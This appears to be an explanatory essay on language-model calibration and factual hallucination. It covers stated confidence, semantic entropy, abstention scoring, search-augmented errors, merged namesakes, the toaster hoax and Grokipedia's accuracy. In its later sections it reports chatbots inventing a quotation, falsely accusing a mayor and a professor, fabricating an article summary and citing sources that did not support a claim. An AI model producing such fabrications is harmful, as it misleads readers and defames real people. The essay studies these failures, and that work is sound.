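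Models were still overconfident in some 2026 tests. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports a calibration error of 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence on a set of scientific claims. A measure that combined the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points. The stated confidence of small models can be much less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

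ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions, some of which asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is not universal. None of the question types tests history, though, and one is mathematics, which was easy for most of the models.

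*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of confidence on 99 trivia questions. The first is the percentage a model stated with its answer. The second is the model's later judgment of how likely that answer was to be true. The third is agreement, the share of three further answers to the same question that matched the original. ROC-AUC measures how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

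| Measure | DeepSeek Flash, Brier | DeepSeek Flash, ROC-AUC | Claude Sonnet 5, Brier | Claude Sonnet 5, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.042 | 95.6 | 0.049 | 93.7 |
| Percentage from a second question | 0.132 | 92.0 | 0.061 | 95.9 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.057 | 76.5 | 0.148 | 79.0 |

DeepSeek Flash was right 90.9% of the time. If it had stated that figure as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.083. Its actual score was 0.042 (lower is better), so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The calibration errors were small, at 2.9 points for DeepSeek Flash and 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, and the questions came from TriviaQA, a test that OpenAI already considered saturated in 2024.

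Stated confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy on harder questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) drew some of its questions from SimpleQA and used a similar request for a percentage. Models from several developers consistently gave high confidence for wrong answers, and their confidence was almost always near zero when they said they did not know. The percentage therefore added little to what a reader could already learn from the wording of the answer.

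The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, one of which was to ask for the probability of being wrong. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold as a result. An editor who checked only claims below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different list depending on the wording.

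Faulty marking can also make a model look overconfident, because a right answer marked wrong looks the same as a confident error. Meyer and colleagues read every apparent error and found that four of DeepSeek Flash's and three of Claude Sonnet 5's were correct answers. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty.

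The only test on biographies is small. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim as a percentage. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The difference is in the right direction, but a reader would still expect a claim rated 83% to be true, and five errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

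Training a model to state its confidence more accurately may not require teaching it new facts. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that predicted their accuracy well, but it was almost unrelated to the direction for stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that the stated percentage matched the accuracy predicted by the first direction improved calibration four to seven times. The models therefore contained a better estimate of their accuracy than the one they stated, at least on the questions tested.

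### When repeated answers disagree

Another way to detect a guess is to ask the question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, so even someone who didn't know the right date could tell it was guessing. OpenAI asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly equaled its accuracy, and matched it more closely than the model's stated confidence did.

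OpenAI counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, which works for names but not for sentences. "Bell was born in Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh was Bell's birthplace" agree completely, yet a comparison of the text would count them as different. Farquhar and colleagues solved this with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, allowing some randomness in its choice of words.
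2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Calculate −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the answers in each group.

The entropy is zero if four answers all mean the same, 0.56 if three agree and one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ. A high value is a sign of what Farquhar and colleagues call a confabulation, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

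Across six models from 2023 and earlier and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 79.0 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 69.1 for entropy based on wording alone. A probe scored 68.7 and did worse on types of question missing from its training data.

A biography needs extra steps, because a model asked to write it again may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online, then split the texts into 150 claims and checked them by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. For "Bell was born in 1847", one question might be "When was Bell born?" GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over all the questions about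 that claim.

Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a version of the true-or-false question did slightly better when the researchers discarded at least the most doubtful 20% of claims. The test was small, with about seven claims per person.

The method can give a high entropy when correct answers differ only in how precisely they state a date. When a model was asked when a British satellite broadcaster had launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the year does not imply the full date, so the answers fell into different groups and the entropy was high. The same could happen with a biography that gave a person's birth year in one answer and full date of birth in another.

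The more serious weakness is that an error repeated every time has an entropy of zero, just like a correct answer repeated every time. Asking 100 times instead of four would not help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training text. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three additional answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. One of these errors concerned the historical origin of the ambulance.

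### Telling a model what an error costs

A percentage is useful only if someone acts on it. Kalai and colleagues tested whether models would act on their own confidence by abstaining when told how much an abstention was worth. Under the scoring they had proposed, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Rearranged for a given penalty, the threshold is:

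- *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The thresholds for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 are therefore 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues also expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining, which they considered easier to understand. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns *t* points and an error earns 0, which leaves the threshold the same. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the original scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error.

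In February 2026, researchers gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented each question alone in one condition and with the scoring rule for one of four thresholds in the others. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

Each model answered every question twice, and the researchers also tested a simple safeguard that used both answers. The model judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". The table shows the scores per 100 questions, with one point deducted for each error.

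| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, so the models adjusted their answers to the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues also found that models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But the models didn't adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

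A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that less than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that less than 90% were right. Either result is good evidence of overconfidence, and neither requires asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

The consistency check also improved every model's score at the higher penalties. When the rule set no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining had no benefit, so the model chose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. With no rule stated, the check lowered accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer using the usual accuracy scoring, which rewards guessing, would have rejected it.

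Under the opposite instruction, that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5 mini answered 98.5% of the questions and was right on 21.8% of the total. With no rule stated, it answered 36.8% and was right on 16.0% of the total. The instruction produced about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about six more right ones, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, and the model's earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible. Epoch AI now gives models much the same instruction on SimpleQA Verified, which it describes to them as "a guessing game, not a test".

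Other scoring rules also reveal overconfidence. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) scores all the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so confidence in a wrong answer scores lower than abstaining. All six models tested had negative scores on half of the 12 adapted benchmarks. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it should have abstained, but not how confident it was.

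Kalai and colleagues used the models' default settings and did not intend to rank them. They also accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks for an inventor's birthday does not say how much a wrong date would matter, so a chatbot has to estimate this.

### Guesses and firmly held errors

The consistency check also gives a rough estimate of how many errors are guesses. Each model's share of wrong answers on questions with no rule stated is its accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1.

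| Model | Right, before → after check | Wrong, before → after check | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | About a third |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | About a third |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | About a third |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | About two thirds |

For three of the models, the second answer exposed about two thirds of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about a third of the questions, far more than the others, so it had probably held back many of its guesses before the check began. The remaining errors are not all firmly held, because a guess can come up twice by chance, and the model that judged the answers could have missed a difference between the two answers.

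A model that guesses a birthday could have flagged its answer as unreliable, since its answers vary and are unlikely to be right. It should abstain, give a vaguer date or warn the reader. Training that rewards abstention can help, as can stating a penalty for wrong answers or checking the answer against a second one. But that check also removed between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions.

If the training text repeatedly credits the wrong person with an invention, the model may give that name every time, and a stricter threshold will not remove the error. Stated percentages can still help a little by prompting someone to check the claim. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors every time, and its ROC-AUC of 95.6 is possible only if those four ranked, on average, below at least 90% of its right answers in stated confidence. But correcting such errors takes better training text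 or a reliable source outside the model.

Confidence is even harder to assess when credit for an invention is disputed. If a model answers "Bell" all 100 times it is asked who invented the telephone, its semantic entropy, a measure of how much its answers vary in meaning, is zero. If it states 99% confidence, that may be a fair estimate of its chance of matching a reference answer. Neither figure measures whether the answer leaves out Meucci, Reis and Gray, who also have claims to the invention.

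## What changes when the model looks things up

Most chatbots can now search the web, so they no longer have to rely only on what they learned in training. A search can find an obscure engineer's birth date that a cautious model working from memory would have to decline to give. But the model has to decide when to search, choose among the results, read them and write an answer, and it can make an error at each step.

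### From the question to the answer

A model may answer from memory when it should search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports that models without search got 98.5% to 99.5% of questions within their knowledge right, but only 19% to 39% of those outside it, partly because they often abstained. These results are consistent with models detecting gaps in their knowledge but not searching to fill them, although abstaining may just be a general tendency. Historical questions may be especially risky because they contain no word such as "latest" to suggest a search, and a familiar name might prompt a model to give a date from memory.

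A model that searches may choose bad sources. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. One of Google's Gemini models correctly found no such reports, but added that King Charles III had intervened in the city's affairs. It linked to fake news articles.

The model may also fail to read what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations the same ten search results for each of 223 recent facts, and recorded how often they opened no page and how often they cited pages unfaithfully. A model that opens no page has only the short extracts in the list of results, which might name Bell but omit the sentence about Meucci's caveat. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, Willison describes an older, cruder failure, in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, made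 up an entire summary of an article on a site that blocked its access.

Errors in the writing step can be hard to spot because the answer has a citation. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok models, stated that the singer Feist's father had died in May 2021. According to PolitiFact, the citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which could not have reported a death four years later.

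### Two people with one name

A search for a person's name can return pages about different people who share it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 shared names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave five models the top five passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football.

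A biography that mixes up people with the same name can score 100% on FActScore if Wikipedia supports each fact separately. Chiang and Lee's corrected version groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the facts against only that page. Under this method, the score of a biography that combined three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. Average scores fell by 8% to 16% for two open models, while ChatGPT was better at keeping people with the same name separate.

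More recent evidence suggests that models can tell namesakes apart if they have good information about each. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five systems whether two mentions in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, the mentions referred to different people with the same name, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. The systems got none of the 25 decisions on these pairs right when given only the names, but got 24 right and abstained on one when given descriptions drawn from the sources.

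That is a small test, and the researchers had already attached each description to the right person, which a web search does not do. One small model, Qwen3-8B, also correctly distinguished ten pairs from descriptions alone but merged them when the researchers added the names. One safeguard is to check for namesakes before collecting sources. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles material about experts, does this with one web search and asks the user to choose a person if the name is ambiguous.

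### Accuracy with and without search

SimpleQA Verified is too easy for models with search, so researchers need harder questions to find the remaining errors. In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues published FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that often require several facts. To answer one, a model must add the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Three people confirmed that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Every model used the same search engine, so differences in score reflect how well the models used it. The table gives results for five models, with the wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

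| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 3.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the fewest wrong answers of the five models, although two others got more questions right. All these error rates are higher than a user should expect on ordinary questions, because for two of the four groups of questions, Cheng and colleagues kept only those that an earlier Gemini model could not answer even with search.

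The table does not show how much search helped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 30.6% on FACTS Parametric, which tests recall, but the search test uses different questions, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the benefit of search. The comparison is better for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Cheng and colleagues removed every question it had answered correctly from memory. With search, it got 60.0% of the remaining questions right, up from zero. This somewhat overstates the gain, since a model that misses a question once may get it right by luck the next time.

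Other comparisons on the same questions show that the benefit of search varies widely. On one group of two-step questions, older Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it. These questions replace a name with a description, as in "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?", so a model must identify John Lennon before looking up his birthplace. Search helped much more in the conversations that Fan and colleagues tested, where it halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

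A poor search tool can make a model less accurate than it is without search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool. With two other tools, its accuracy fell to 41.0% and 36.1%. The questions were about recent changes, where a model's memory is often out of date. Memory is more often right about long-settled facts, so search has fewer wrong answers to correct and poor results can turn more right answers into wrong ones.

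Searching more often does not necessarily help. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long search tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 22 searches and DeepSeek-V3.2 fewer than 14, but they scored almost the same (53.9 and 54.4). GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score, 68.8, so newer models also have room to improve.

### The man who did not invent the toaster

Search cannot correct an error that all the sources share. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes how a student joke became such an error. On 6 February 2012 a lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex then edited the article to credit Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, with inventing the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

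A year later Alex created a biography of MacMasters, with a photograph of himself altered to look Victorian. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish government website listed the toaster among the nation's innovations. The Bank of England included MacMasters among 989 eligible candidates for its £50 note. Alex kept adding claims, and when the media repeated them, he cited the reports as evidence. Heather Ford, a researcher in Sydney, calls this circular referencing. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old named Adam noticed that the photograph looked edited and posted his suspicions online.

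The BBC's sources credit Frank Shailor of General Electric with the first patent for a commercially successful electric toaster, in 1909. Some references credit a British firm, Crompton & Company, with an electric toaster in 1893. The correct answer depends on what "invented" means, but MacMasters is wrong under any definition.

Several of the usual checks would have missed the hoax. Before 2022, a comparison with Wikipedia would have labelled the claim "supported". Counting the pages that agree would not have helped either. Suppose each of ten pages has a one-in-five chance of wrongly crediting MacMasters. If the errors were independent, all ten pages would be wrong about once in ten million cases. If nine pages copied the first, all ten would be wrong one time in five. A model that treats copied pages as independent evidence will therefore be far too confident.

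No published test seems to check whether models repeat the MacMasters claim. The nearest is *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which asks models to label Wikipedia articles as hoaxes or real from the text alone. That measures whether a model can recognise a hoax by its writing, not whether it repeats one from other sources. A direct test would ask who invented the electric toaster with search on and off. Search should help now, because Wikipedia redirects searches for MacMasters to a page about hoaxes, while training text may still contain older copies of the story. Before the hoax was exposed, search would have found the false biography.

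### From web page to model and back

A language model can extend this kind of loop by learning a false credit from a web page, or finding it in a search, and repeating it in a new article. Other models can then find that article and treat it as another source. According to press reports from January 2026, GPT-5.2 frequently cited Grokipedia, and assistants from Google and Microsoft used it for obscure factual questions. A model is least likely to find an independent source for such questions.

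Human editors may copy AI-written claims into Wikipedia, where models can then look them up. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) cites a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that people edited a page more after a Grokipedia version of it appeared. The increase was larger where the two versions differed more. The editors may have been copying Grokipedia's claims, correcting Wikipedia's or responding to the extra readers, so the study is evidence that Grokipedia influences Wikipedia editing, but not that errors circulate between the two.

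### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia had more than six million articles within months of its launch in October 2025, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). xAI has not published its method, but some articles contain traces of calls to search tools. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) compared Grokipedia with articles that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory, using 1,000 of the most-edited topics on Wikipedia. They took up to ten claims from each article and had a model check the claims.

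| | Grokipedia | GPT-5 mini from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Wikipedia supports | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Claims Wikipedia contradicts | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Claims Wikipedia does not settle | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Average length in words | 7,376 | 2,016 |

Grokipedia's rate of contradicted claims was more than twice as high, but both rates were low. Its articles were also over three times as long, so they had more room for details that Wikipedia omits. When Saeed and Razniewski checked claims against other selected websites, the gap in supported claims shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9. The two systems use different models, so the comparison is not evidence that search made Grokipedia worse. It shows that access to sources does not guarantee greater accuracy, at least on heavily documented topics.

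Saeed and Razniewski also found a Grokipedia article that blended three men named Martin Schmidt, and another that confused a politician with a basketball player. They picked these examples while looking for signs of how Grokipedia works, so the examples don't show how often it merges people. In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, reviewed the article about himself, a subject he knew well, and gave it a C. The article's errors included a false account of why he had become a Christian. He chose only this one article, and he was judging the first version.

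Larger comparisons mostly measure things other than accuracy, such as political neutrality or sourcing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles on members of government for political neutrality. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the sources of 1,000 heavily edited pairs in September 2026. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. In articles on history and society, academic works made up 14% of Grokipedia's sources and 36% of Wikipedia's. Fewer academic sources make it harder for a reader to trace a disputed invention to a historian's work, though the type of source doesn't determine whether a claim is correct.

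### Errors reported from systems in use

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by AI models in five months of a trial that began in February 2026. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. Most of the errors were about recent images and videos, but at least one was an invented quotation. Grok attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, a statement that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

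The 39 errors do not give an error rate, because Full Fact did not publish the total number of answers and some entries on its list cover several models. Full Fact also chose claims that were already misleading people. OpenAI and Google objected that it had used developer channels instead of the ordinary chatbots, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said its current system consistently debunked the same claims, but Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the system could have found published fact checks. Several models in the trial had corrected themselves this way.

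Well-known early cases of false accusations by language models came to light because someone complained or a journalist noticed. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reports that ChatGPT accused an Australian mayor of bribery in a case where he had been the whistleblower. Verdict describes ChatGPT's false accusation against an American law professor, which cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist.

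Such collections are likely to miss invented testimony from the more distant past, because the people it is attributed to can't object, as a living mayor can. If a chatbot invented a letter by Meucci, who died in 1889, about his telephone, someone would have to search his papers to show that he never wrote it, and few readers will do that.
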